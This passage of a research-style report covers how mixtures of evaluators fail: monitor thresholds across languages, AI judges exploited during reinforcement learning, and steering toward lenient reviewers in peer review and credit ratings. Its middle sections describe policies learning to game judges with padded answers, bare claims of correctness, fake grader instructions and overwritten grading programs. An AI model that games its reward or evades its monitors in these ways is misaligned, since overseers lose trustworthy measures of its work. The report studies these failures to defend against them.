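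In the biography task, no threshold reached the 5% target. The judge gave only whole-number scores, and even the strictest threshold flagged a quarter of the acceptable biographies. The sample was small, and the percentages are consistent with the judge catching 10 of 34 padded biographies and wrongly flagging 15 of the other 59, which is hardly better than flagging at random.

A false alarm rate also depends on the data used to measure it. For a coding task, Wong and colleagues set a probe's thresholds using unrelated examples of deception. The threshold meant to give 5% false alarms gave 9.6% on the coding task, and the one meant to give 10% gave 39.7%. Cunningham and colleagues saw a smaller shift in the other direction. Two of their systems, set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, refused 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's own traffic. Evaluators with the same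 overall rate can still have different rates for some groups of users. When Cunningham and colleagues set a probe and their ordinary classifiers to the same overall rate, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

An operator could try to equalise recall instead, but this can greatly increase false alarms. In medical chat, Wong and colleagues' probe caught 18% of the cheating at a false alarm rate of 10.4%. Lowering the threshold raised its recall to 75% and its false alarm rate to 48.1%. That rate might be tolerable in the first stage of a cascade, where a false alarm only triggers one more check, but it would be unreasonable for a monitor that blocks answers.

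To catch the most harmful items for a given number of false alarms, the operator should work out how many more harmful items a slightly lower threshold on each monitor would catch per extra false alarm, rather than aim for either kind of equality. Lowering the threshold where that ratio is highest and raising it where it is lowest catches more harmful items for the same number of false alarms, until the ratios are equal. Unfortunately, if harm is equally common everywhere, this gives the highest thresholds to the monitors that are worst at telling harmful from harmless, so the traffic they cover gets very little protection. The operator can close this coverage gap only by accepting more false alarms or finding a better monitor.

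### Languages and the people who read them

With human moderators, territories usually follow languages. Let p be the share of harmful posts in some language or dialect that reach the team that understands it. Then

recall = p × (that team's recall) + (1 − p) × (other teams' recall on those posts)

If 70% of violating posts reach a team that catches 90% of them, and the rest go to people who catch half, recall is 78%. A cascade is the special case where the remaining posts add nothing to recall, because nobody else looks at them after they are dropped. The misrouting of Arabic posts that BSR suspected at Meta would mean that only a small share reached the more accurate team.

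Coverage depends on staffing even when the routing is perfect. If a classifier flags 1,000 posts a day in each of two languages and a moderator can read 100, a team of ten can read every flagged post in one language, while a team of two can read only 200 in the other. If the second team picks posts at random, it catches a fifth of the harmful posts it would catch by reading them all. Reading the highest-scoring posts first would reduce the loss. The operator could also raise the classifier's threshold in the second team's language until it flags only 200 posts, which would remove the backlog from the statistics but might leave most of the harmful posts in it online.

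The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish how many moderators they have for each official EU language and indicators of how accurate their automated tools are in each. The moderator counts are hard to interpret without the volume of posts in each language, since five moderators may be enough for Maltese but far too few for German. The requirement also leaves out Arabic, Turkish and other languages that many people in Europe use but that are not official EU languages.

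AI monitors can process many languages, so an operator may run one monitor with one threshold on all traffic. An overall false alarm rate of 0.1% could then hide a rate of 1% in a less common language. That language could instead have hardly any false alarms but very low recall, if the monitor gives low scores to text it can't interpret. OpenAI's figures for its GPT-5 biology monitor are not divided by language, so they don't rule out either problem.

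Translating everything into English first would let the strongest monitor check every post, but translation would then be the first stage of a cascade, and r₁ would be the share of harmful posts that are still recognisably harmful in translation. That share could be much lower for slang, dialect and coded insults than for plain text, and a better English monitor would not recover meaning lost in translation.

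## What training does to a mixture with one weak judge

A judge that supplies a training reward changes the policy it judges, so each wrong verdict affects what the judge sees next. This differs from a monitor missing a harmful post, which doesn't directly change the people who write posts.

### How a policy finds a loophole

A policy can learn to exploit a judge without any intention to deceive. It samples its answers partly at random, so it occasionally produces an odd one, such as an empty answer, a confident assertion with no working, or a solution padded with irrelevant points. If the judge wrongly accepts one of these, the training algorithm makes similar answers slightly more likely. The policy then produces more of them, the judge accepts more of them, and training reinforces them further.

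Most of the 2026 experiments on this use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In this algorithm the policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and answers with above-average rewards for their group become more likely. The number of wrongful rewards that a behaviour can expect to collect in one training step is

wrongful rewards per step = N × p × f

where N is the number of outputs sampled in the step, p is the share of them that show the behaviour, and f is the judge's false acceptance rate for that behaviour. With 256 outputs, a behaviour that appears in 4% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time collects about six wrongful rewards per step. One that fools the judge 95% of the time but appears in only 0.1% of outputs collects about one every four steps.

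A behaviour that the judge wrongly rewards won't necessarily become more common, because GRPO compares each answer with the rest of its group. It becomes more common only if the judge accepts answers that show it more often than it accepts the policy's answers in general.

Once a loophole is common, training can quickly make a policy's answers worse. In one experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the policy wrote only 320 responses over 20 rounds of GRPO. The share of test answers that the judge accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of test answers that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. More than half of the accepted answers were already wrong before training, so the policy needed little exploration to find the loophole.

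### Predicting which loophole comes first

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether the formula predicts exploitation before training starts. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, mathematics problems and seven AI judges that could see the correct answer. They took 14 types of worthless answer that earlier research had shown to fool such judges, including strings of symbols, bare claims of correctness and fake instructions to the grader. They measured f by showing each judge an example of each type on 471 problems.

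The policy almost never produced these answers by itself (19 times in 174,760 responses), so the researchers added them to its fine-tuning data. Each type made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and they rotated these percentages between runs so that a type's frequency did not depend on how easily it fooled the judges. Then they trained the policy for 300 steps of 256 outputs each, with the judge as the only source of reward.

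An exploit took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first exploit to take hold was the one with the most expected wrongful rewards. That exploit had the highest false acceptance rate in only six of these runs and was the policy's most frequent type in only two. No exploit took hold below 1.92 expected wrongful rewards per step.

Overall accuracy was a poor guide to which judges were safe. One fine-tuned judge was 97.9% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the original model. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the planted types on more than 60% of problems, far more often than the original did.

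All the exploits arose on hard problems, which the policy had initially solved only once or twice in eight attempts. GRPO divides each answer's lead over its group by the spread of the group's rewards. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer gets a boost of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

A worthless answer that the judge accepts gets an advantage of 1.9 if the judge accepts 20% of the group and 0.7 if it accepts 64%, so it gains much more when most genuine attempts in the group fail. This is a problem for mixtures because specialised topics are often both hard for the policy and short of good judges.

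Blocking one type of worthless answer did little to prevent exploitation. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a fixed rule that rejected one such type. In two runs, they blocked the type that had originally won, but another type took hold, and the first exploit came only 10 or 20 steps later than before. In the other two, they blocked the type with the highest false acceptance rate, and the original winner won again.

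Planted answers replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs. Six further runs with only 3% to 3.8% planted also matched the formula's predictions, but without any planting, no exploit appeared within 300 steps. The formula therefore seems good at ranking loopholes that a policy already produces, though the study gives no estimate of how often policies find them without planting.

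### How much the judge's ability matters

One view is that a judge is safe as long as it is well ahead of the policy, and another is that the judge's own ability matters, whatever the policy's level. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tried to separate the two by training policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics against eight judges, in 12 pairings. The judges did not see the correct answers.

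The table shows results for the smaller policy, which initially solved 33% of the test problems. Ability is the probability that the judge scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one. The last column shows how far the judge's false acceptance rate moved from its starting value toward 100%, where 1 means it reached 100%.

| Judge | Ability at start | Answers accepted, start to step 150 | Answers correct at step 150 | How far fooled |
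| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.740 | 68% to 100% | 9% | 0.98 |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 0.759 | 62% to 100% | 2% | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.762 | 60% to 91% | 11% | 0.83 |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 0.829 | 59% to 94% | 21% | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.842 | 60% to 88% | 30% | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.844 | 57% to 91% | 25% | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.885 | 47% to 58% | 33% | 0.37 |

Even the best judge did not raise the policy's accuracy, but the judge may not be the reason, because rewarding this policy for answers that were actually correct produced no detectable gain either. Rewarding correct answers did raise the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, while no judge clearly raised it.

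Across the 12 pairings, the final depth of exploitation correlated at −0.69 with the judge's ability and at −0.30 with the gap between judge and policy. The 3B Qwen judge, paired with the small policy, was halfway to being completely fooled 3.5 times sooner than the 7B one, paired with the larger policy. The gap view predicts the opposite, because the gap was wider in the first pair. Wang can't formally separate the two views with so few pairings, especially since the judge's ability is part of the formula for the gap.

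The exploits in this study were fluent solutions with a wrong set-up or an arithmetic slip, not strange strings of symbols, so a filter for obviously worthless answers would miss them. In one that the 7B Qwen judge accepted, every step was right except the final addition.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, on open-ended medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. Three leading models served as a reference panel. Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited about 10% of all criteria in medicine and 20% in science, while the strong judge wrongly credited about 5% in both.

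The researchers then took the criteria for which a policy had gained credit since the previous checkpoint and measured the share that all three reference models rejected. Under the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. So the weak judge, which wrongly credited one criterion in ten before training, came to be wrong about most of the criteria it newly credited.

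The wrongly credited answers typically met only half of a two-part requirement, left the required point unstated, or only touched on the right topic. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake about a seventh as often. It also could not make up for a poor rubric. When the reference models compared medical answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts, partly because the trained model had become wordy and less accurate. Each configuration had only one training run, so the exact figures may partly reflect chance.

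Leniency in a judge seems to be more dangerous than harshness. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why computer access rules had allowed or blocked a request. The researchers could calculate exactly which facts mattered to each decision. One judge checked whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision but did not penalize irrelevant ones, so the model learned to pad its explanations. The judge's score reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the true score instead raised that score to 0.87.

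Arunkumar and colleagues compared judges that were equally prone to preferring the worse of two explanations and found that lenient ones did about 2.3 times as much damage as harsh ones. Lenient judges also did more damage in a second set of experiments, but the results were too imprecise to confirm how much more. This is probably because a lenient judge rewards a bad habit, whereas a harsh one mostly withholds rewards from good answers.

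### Collapses across other studies

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and concluded that the kind of error matters more than its rate. Purely random errors multiply the useful training signal by

J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate

If a judge reverses 40% of its verdicts at random, J is 0.2. The policy should learn about five times more slowly, but still in the right direction. Errors that a policy can trigger deliberately behave very differently. (Here "deliberately" again means only that training has reinforced the behaviour.) These are some of the cases in the review:

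| Fault in the reward | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Reversed verdicts on 40% of mathematics questions | 72.0% accuracy, against 75.9% without errors |
| Programming tests that pass some wrong programs | Training reward inflated by 8.4 points, accuracy on new problems almost unchanged |
| A checker that accepts any answer with a certain keyword | 0.6% accuracy, against 85.6% without the fault |
| An AI judge that accepts a generic opening phrase | 94% of outputs reduced to that phrase |
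| A grading program that the policy can overwrite | 99.9% of outputs cheated, 1.2% accuracy |

One exception is a Llama model that collapsed when researchers reversed 30% of verdicts at random, although J was still 0.4. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a model from the Qwen family.

### A weak judge on one slice

In all these experiments a weak judge scored everything the policy wrote. In a mixture like CGPO, the prompt's task determines the judge, so a weak medical judge would score only medical answers. In a single turn the policy can't choose its judge, because the prompt is fixed before it writes anything. (It may have more influence in longer conversations, or where a router reads its answers.)

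But a policy can learn from a judge without choosing it, because medical prompts keep arriving. The formula applies to them with N as the number of medical outputs. If 5% of 256 outputs are medical, a behaviour that appears in 10% of them and that the judge wrongly rewards 60% of the time receives 0.77 of these rewards per step. It would receive 15 if the same judge scored every output.

In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, exploits took hold after 234 to 804 wrongful rewards. At a constant rate, a model would collect 234 in about 300 steps with the mixture, or about 15 if the weak judge scored every input. The real times would be shorter because the model exploits the judge more often as it is rewarded for doing so, and the number of rewards needed may differ in other set-ups. Limiting the weak judge to a small share of inputs probably delays exploitation, but it could still take hold in a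 long training run.

Overall accuracy could even rise in the meantime. If accuracy on the medical slice fell from 60% to 2% while accuracy on everything else rose from 80% to 85%, the average would go from 79% to about 81%.

A weak judge's effect on the slices it doesn't judge depends on how much the policy's behaviour there relies on the same parameters. In the closest experiment to a mixture, Li, Pandey and Chen (*Wrong the Same Way*, 2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the checker's overall false acceptance rate constant.

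When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training cut the share of these answers among rewarded answers from about 13% to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64 problems, its share ended at 16% on average, and true accuracy was 84% instead of 97%. Giving the model separate parameters for each problem removed the difference. With shared parameters, accepting a wrong answer on one problem makes it more likely on the others, and rejecting it makes it less likely.

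Their analysis can be simplified to two slices whose prompts influence each other equally. The overall push on a habit is then

push = s × p₁ × (f₁ − V₁) + (1 − s) × p₂ × (f₂ − V₂)

The weak judge's share of the prompts is s. Subscript 1 marks the weak judge's prompts and subscript 2 marks all the others. As before, p is how often the policy shows the habit and f is how often the judge accepts it. V is how often the judge accepts the policy's answers overall. If the total is positive, training makes the habit more common.

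Suppose a weak judge grades 5% of the prompts and accepts 80% of answers that show the habit, but only 50% of answers overall. The other judges never accept answers that show the habit and accept 60% of answers overall. If the policy shows the habit in 2% of its answers on both sets of prompts, the other judges push it down 38 times as hard as the weak judge pushes it up. If the habit appears in 40% of answers on the weak judge's prompts and 0.5% elsewhere, the weak judge's push is about twice as strong as the others', and the habit begins to spread. The other judges then see more of it and push back harder, so it may level off.

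In this model, a mixture's good judges protect it fairly well from general bad habits, such as empty answers. They protect it less from habits that suit the weak judge's topic, such as inventing clinical trials, because answers with those habits rarely go to the good judges.

The toy experiment is limited because all its problems had equally good checkers and the outcome depended on the training settings. Even when all 64 problems shared the same wrong answer, the final share ranged from 2% to 56% over ten runs. A larger model may also learn to behave differently by topic, in which case the habit would stay on the weak judge's slice, where the good judges could not correct it.

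Evidence from larger models suggests that habits can spread from one domain to another. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training a model on sycophancy raised its rate of gaming coding tasks from 4.2% to 28.3%. But each model trained on only one domain, whereas in a mixture good judges would penalise the habit in the other domains.

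Arunkumar and colleagues tested their padding model on 80 decisions made under real access rules, which were not in its training data. The model still padded, citing almost every relevant fact but also enough irrelevant ones to make up about 30% of its citations. This tied for the worst precision of any model tested, but its F1 score, which combines precision with coverage of the relevant facts, was the highest.

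Useful skills spread too, though unevenly. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that training on chat prompts with a reward model improved mathematics and coding almost as much as training on mathematics did. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026), training a Qwen model on mathematics raised its average success rate on prompts with precise instructions by 6.5 percentage points, but the share of those prompts it got right at least once in 32 attempts fell by 9.8 points.

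No published study appears to test a mixture directly by training one policy on several slices, with a weak judge on only one, and measuring bad habits on the others. The policy would quite likely learn bad habits on the slice with the weak judge, but it is an open question whether they would spread to the slices with good judges.

### Why more judges may not help

In January 2026, Rentschler and Roberts tried to solve the problem with more evaluators in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, training a 4-billion-parameter policy on grade-school mathematics. The reward came from the logarithm of the probability an evaluator assigned to "yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. When the policy was its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed in longer training while the reward kept rising.

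The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the policy itself and three models from other developers. The reward became smoother, but the same late collapse followed. The policy had found formulaic arguments that most of the evaluators endorsed, even when the answer was wrong.

These evaluators shared a weakness, but not every exploit works on every judge. Wang showed a Llama judge some of the wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. The answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge had little effect on it, and the ones that had fooled the two larger Qwen judges had some effect. A panel would probably stop many of the exploits that fool its weakest member, but fewer of those that fool its strongest.

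Adding judges to a mixture doesn't protect it the way adding them to a panel does, because only one judge still evaluates each output. Suppose each of nine judges has a 10% chance of being vulnerable to a particular exploit, independently of the others. A panel of all nine that decides by majority vote is vulnerable only if at least five of them are, and the chance of that is about 0.1%. A mixture of the same nine has a 61% chance of containing at least one vulnerable judge, though each judge controls only its own slice of the inputs, which limits the immediate damage. Real judges share many errors, so a real panel would be much less safe than this calculation suggests.

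Adding judges that check different things can make matters worse if the operator sums their scores. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) gave policies one reward for correct answers and another for short ones. Short answers are easier to produce than correct ones, so the policies drifted toward short wrong answers. With the two rewards added together, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 22% of problems within four attempts. When the model received the brevity reward only for correct answers, it solved 58%. The vetoes in CGPO avoid this particular problem.

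Rentschler and Roberts had more success with a set-up that resembles a mixture. They told the evaluator the correct answer on a random 10% of prompts and had it judge the rest unaided. Accuracy stayed stable. With correct answers on only 1% of prompts, it declined slightly but did not collapse. A good judge on a small part of the traffic apparently kept the policy's accuracy from collapsing on the rest, so spread in judge quality between prompts can help the operator.

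Gupta and Joshi describe experiments with less encouraging results, in which a perfectly accurate checker replaced a faulty one at regular intervals. Using the accurate checker every tenth step was enough to turn plateaus into delays. Preventing collapse required using it every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the behaviour that triggered the fault.

The form of the reward may explain some of the difference. With a logarithmic reward, raising the probability of "yes" from 90% to 99% increases the policy's reward by about 0.1, while a drop from 90% to 0.1% reduces it by 6.8. A few confident rejections can therefore outweigh many small wrongful gains. With pass-or-fail rewards, like those from CGPO's judges, one rejection lowers the reward about as much as one wrongful acceptance raises it.

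The random choice of prompts probably helped as well. Rentschler and Roberts's policy could not distinguish the prompts that came with a known answer, so it could not behave well on those and cheat on the others. In a mixture divided by topic, the prompt usually reveals which judge will score the answer. An operator with a weak medical judge would therefore do better to send a random share of medical prompts to a stronger judge than to rely on good judges for other topics. The two experiments don't show whether that share should be nearer 1% or 50%.

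## When the judged party can influence who judges it

A policy in training can only exploit the evaluator assigned to its prompt, but authors, companies and users can sometimes get a different evaluator by changing the input or influencing the assignment. This is called steering. It changes the share of inputs that each evaluator receives, which has so far been a constant in the accuracy formula.

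In the first section's example, a 97% accurate evaluator and a 60% accurate one that received 5% of inputs had an overall accuracy of 95.2%. If steering raises the weak evaluator's share to 80%, overall accuracy becomes

0.20 × 0.97 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.194 + 0.480 = 0.674

or 67.4%, although neither evaluator has changed. An operator who retested both evaluators on the old test items would get 97% and 60% again, and would see the problem only by also watching the shares.

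Even 67.4% may be too high, because it assumes that the weak evaluator is as accurate on items steered to it as on its old inputs. Suppose it is like the lenient evaluator in the first section, which was also 60% accurate but passed 80% of bad items. People with good items have little reason to steer them, so the steered items may be mostly bad. If they are all bad, the evaluator is right about only 20% of them.

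### The steering argument

The argument that inputs will drift toward lenient evaluators has four premises:

1. Evaluators differ in leniency.
2. The assignment depends on features that the judged party can affect.
3. The judged party gains from acceptance.
4. The judged party can learn which features matter.

The first premise is rarely in doubt. Even on a single coding task, the AI judges in Wong and colleagues' study differed widely in how much cheating they caught.

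Whether the second premise holds depends on the design. People who post on social media choose the language they write in, and authors choose the subject area under which they submit a paper. When the evaluator is assigned from the prompt alone, as in CGPO, the policy can't influence which evaluator judges it, at least in a single turn, but users still can because they write the prompts.

Most authors and applicants gain from acceptance, but some people, such as a reviewer who wants a rival's paper rejected, try to influence who judges a submission so that it fails. A policy has no stake in the verdict, but training leads it to influence who judges its outputs as if it did.

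Operators can undermine the fourth premise by hiding the assignment rule. This works best when the judged party gets few attempts, because verdicts give information about the evaluator. An evaluator that accepts 40% of bad items will accept at least one out of five 92% of the time, compared with 10% for an evaluator that accepts 2%. Hiding the rule is even less useful against a policy, which receives thousands of verdicts in training and can be shaped by the rule without knowing it.

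Random assignment prevents any judged party from influencing which evaluator it gets, because no feature of the input affects the draw. But it also ignores what the operator knows about which evaluator suits which input. Conference organisers have spent several years looking for a compromise between random assignment and matching each input to the most suitable evaluator.

### Bidding for papers

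NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, received more than 21,000 submissions in its latest round, according to *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026). That is too many for a person to match to reviewers, so software does it. Reviewers look through titles and abstracts and bid on papers to show how much they would like to review each one. The software combines these bids with a measure of how closely each paper resembles the reviewer's past work, giving every reviewer-paper pair a similarity score. The usual algorithm then picks the assignment with the highest total score.

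Bids give reviewers a lot of influence. AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference, published its 2026 formula in a blog post, *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026). The software raises the text-based score, which lies between 0 and 1, to a power of 1 for no bid, 0.4 for "willing" and 0.25 for "eager". A reviewer with a score of 0.3 who bids "eager" therefore gets 0.74 and ranks above a much better qualified reviewer who has a score of 0.7 and did not bid.

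An author can't bid to review their own paper, but a friend on the reviewing committee can, and may then recommend acceptance whatever the paper's merits. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang et al., 2020) quotes a report about one computer science community where investigators found committee members and authors colluding to bid for and promote each other's papers. It also describes "torpedo reviewing", in which reviewers seek out papers they dislike to reject them.

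The researchers simulated a conference with 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers to measure how much dishonest bids can affect reviewer assignments, using data from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018. Each paper needed three reviewers, and nobody could review more than six papers. The data contained no bids, so the researchers generated honest ones that resembled the bidding at NeurIPS 2016. They then added one dishonest reviewer, who bid for a single target paper and against all the others.

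Reviewers ranked outside the top four for text similarity had little chance of getting the target paper without a bid, and the eighth-ranked reviewer never got it. With dishonest bids, the eighth-ranked reviewer always got it, and the hundredth-ranked reviewer got it more than a quarter of the time.

In *Making Paper Reviewing Robust to Bid Manipulation Attacks*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) found even larger effects in a synthetic conference with an older NeurIPS scoring formula. Reviewers ranked between 16th and 31st went from no chance of assignment to more than 70%, and even those ranked below 2,000th reached 40%. Both simulations estimate the effect of a dishonest bid when everyone else bids honestly. They don't estimate how many reviewers bid dishonestly.

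*Tradeoffs in Preventing Manipulation in Paper Bidding for Reviewer Assignment* (Jecmen, Shah and colleagues, 2022) gives several reasons against the obvious remedy of abolishing bidding. Bids can reveal interests that a reviewer's past papers don't show and correct mistakes in the text matching, and reviewers report more confidence in their reviews of papers they bid on. Text matching may also be open to manipulation. *Vulnerability of Automated Text Matching–Based Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* (Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah) examines ways to manipulate it, and Xing and Brian cite related work by Hsieh as evidence that colluders can raise their text scores without changing their bids.

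### Capping the probability of a match

The defence in the 2020 paper lets people bid as they like but limits what any bid can achieve. Instead of one fixed assignment, the algorithm calculates a probability F for each pair of reviewer r and paper p. It solves this problem:

maximise Σ SᵣₚFᵣₚ over all pairs, subject to

0 ≤ Fᵣₚ ≤ Qᵣₚ for every pair

Σₚ Fᵣₚ ≤ k for every reviewer

Σᵣ Fᵣₚ = ℓ for every paper

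S is the similarity score, k is the maximum number of papers per reviewer, and ℓ is the number of reviewers each paper needs. The organisers choose the cap, Q. If they set it to 0.5 everywhere, no reviewer has more than a 50% chance of getting any particular paper. The total and all the limits are weighted sums, so this is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. The procedure took about 41 seconds on the ICLR data.

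The solution is a table of probabilities, but reviewers need a definite list of papers. The algorithm looks for a loop of reviewer-paper pairs whose probabilities are not yet 0 or 1. It either raises every second probability in the loop and lowers the others by the same amount, or does the reverse, until one of them reaches 0 or 1. It chooses the direction at random, with odds that leave each pair's average probability unchanged. It repeats this until every probability is 0 or 1.

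A small example shows how the cap lowers total similarity. Ann's similarity is 0.9 with paper X and 0.5 with paper Y, while Bob's is 0.4 with X and 0.8 with Y. If each paper needs one reviewer, the best assignment gives X to Ann and Y to Bob, for a total of 1.7. With a 50% cap, the algorithm must use that assignment half the time and the reverse, which totals 0.9, the other half. The average falls to 1.3, or 76% of the best total. At a large conference, the next-best reviewer is usually almost as good, and a 50% cap kept 90.8% of the best total on the ICLR data.

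In the simulation, the dishonest reviewer's chance never rose above 50%. This cap applies however the reviewer manipulates the score, including through text matching. But a 50% chance is still high, and the best dishonest strategy remains very simple. For reviewers with very low text similarity, the cap sometimes made dishonest bidding slightly more successful, because it makes more reviewers candidates for each paper.

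The cap probably worsens reviewer matches most on narrow subjects. Suppose only three reviewers understand a paper. Without a cap, the paper could go to all three, but with a 50% cap it gets at most one and a half of them on average. A figure like 90.8% is a total over all papers, so it could be high even if reviewers on a small topic are badly matched, which is the kind of coverage gap that a cap should prevent. The 2020 paper includes a variant that maximises the expected similarity of the worst-served paper instead of the total.

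A cap can also be impossible to meet if there are too few eligible reviewers. A paper that needs three reviewers must have at least six eligible ones under a 50% cap and 30 under a 10% cap. One of the smaller datasets had only 24 reviewers, so a 10% cap was impossible there.

Two dishonest reviewers on the same paper are much worse than one, since they can outvote a third, honest reviewer. The researchers prove that limiting arbitrary pairs of reviewers is NP-hard, but keeping reviewers from the same institution off the same paper is easy. When they divided the ICLR reviewers into random groups of 15 and allowed only one per group on each paper, similarity did not fall any further.

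Similarity only predicts how good a review will be. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, Saveski and Jecmen (2023) used the random draws at real conferences to estimate how randomisation affected review quality itself, and found that it reduced quality only marginally.

### Bidding since 2020

Wu and colleagues chose to trust bids less rather than limit every match. They train a model on everyone's bids to predict how much each reviewer would want each paper, based on features such as subject area and text similarity. The software then uses these predictions in place of the bids. A reviewer who bids only on a friend's paper gains nothing, because the model learns little about their real interests and may rank them lower for it.

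Groups can still distort the model. With ten colluders who knew everything about the system, a reviewer ranked 51st had a 22% chance of getting the target paper. The researchers therefore added a check that recalculates the score for each likely match without the reviewer's own bids or those of the few other people who raised it most. If the reviewer then drops out of the paper's top 50, the software removes the match.

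This caught nearly all the successful attacks by groups no larger than the organisers had assumed. When the organisers allowed for four colluders and there were five, it caught about 40%. Allowing for five also removed 66% of honest reviewers in the top 50 for a paper and 14% of those in the top five, and left 24 of the 2,446 papers short of reviewers.

This defence also weakens the reason to bid honestly. Jecmen and colleagues found in their 2022 comparison that most of the reviewers they sampled would have received the same papers under Wu and colleagues' system without bidding. Under a standard system, not bidding would have changed a median of two papers per reviewer.

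In 2026, AAAI used a capped, randomised assignment for the 22,495 papers and 24,854 reviewers in its first phase. The algorithm also gives diminishing credit for each increase in a pair's probability, which spreads the assignments out further. It penalises reciprocal pairs, in which two reviewers bid on and receive each other's papers. Cui and colleagues report that it kept 97.2% of the best possible similarity. It produced no reciprocal pairs, while the previous year's algorithm would have produced 950.

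Reciprocal pairs can arise innocently, so some of the 950 may not involve collusion. Nobody knows who the colluders are, so it is also hard to say how many the change stopped. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, a 2024 study, planted fake rings in realistic bidding data and concluded that software can't detect them effectively from bids and authorship alone.

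Some reviewers now recruit publicly. Xing and Brian describe social media posts in which reviewers look for strangers willing to exchange bids and high scores. In August 2026, AAAI told its community that it had received evidence of such coordination (AAAI, 2026). For its 2027 conference, it banned reciprocal pairs resulting from mutual bids in the main assignment runs and promised to audit the reviews of any that remained. Penalties range from rejection without review to multi-year bans.

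These arrangements are puzzling because each partner has a strong reason to cheat. Once a colluder has the partner's paper, inflating the review takes effort and risks punishment but brings no benefit, because the partner decides separately how to review the colluder's paper. In Xing and Brian's model, this is true no matter how valuable a publication is, so a single exchange between strangers should never work. They argue that the deals survive because deadlines recur every few months, authors see the reviews of their own papers, and the groups remember who kept their word.

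If they are right, random assignment has a second benefit. When a colluder fails to get the partner's paper, the partner can't tell whether the colluder bid on it and lost the draw or never bid. That makes it much harder for the group to punish people who break their promises. This is a prediction of the model, and no conference has tested it.

Xing and Brian also simulated the damage. A two-person deal raised a paper's chance of acceptance by 3.2 percentage points. Colluders displaced 70 honest papers, but the average quality of accepted papers changed by only 0.002. The best detector they tested reached an F1 score of 0.322. In *CABAL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with AI agents reviewing 100 synthetic papers. Collusive bids more than doubled the colluders' success in getting their target papers. The colluders then scored those papers about two points higher on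 a ten-point scale than honest reviewers did, but the effects on the conference as a whole were modest. An organiser who looked only at overall statistics would probably miss the collusion in both studies.

### Shopping for credit ratings

Companies and banks that sell bonds pay rating agencies to assess how likely the bonds are to default, and a better rating usually lets them borrow more cheaply. Skreta and Veldkamp's *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009) models a seller who can see ratings from several agencies and publish only the most favourable one.

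A simplified version shows the main effect. Suppose each agency's rating equals the bond's true quality plus a random error that follows a bell curve, averages zero and has a standard deviation of s. The agencies are equally strict and their errors are independent. If the seller publishes only the best rating, its average is

true quality + m × s

where m is 0 with one agency, 0.56 with two, 0.85 with three and 1.16 with five. If s is one grade on the rating scale, a seller who consults three agencies gets a rating that is on average 0.85 grades too high.

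The steering argument therefore doesn't always need its first premise. If the judged party can see the verdicts before choosing among them, random disagreement between evaluators is enough to inflate its results, even when no evaluator is more lenient on average. Adding evaluators makes this inflation worse, whereas combining their verdicts in a panel would reduce error.

Skreta and Veldkamp's main point is that shopping inflates published ratings more when bonds are complicated. Agencies largely agree about simple bonds, so s is small and sellers gain little by shopping. Agencies disagree more about complicated ones, so the published ratings are inflated even though each agency's own estimates are unbiased. Investors who knew how many agencies the seller had consulted could subtract m × s, but a seller has no reason to tell them. In this simplified model, requiring sellers to publish every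 rating they obtain would remove the inflation, as long as investors looked at the average.

### Training a router for the worst case

Slightly altered inputs can also change which decision-maker a learned router selects, as Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) show in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*. Their defence is to train the router for the worst such change.

Ordinary training penalises the router for choosing an expert who would get the item wrong. The researchers add a second penalty:

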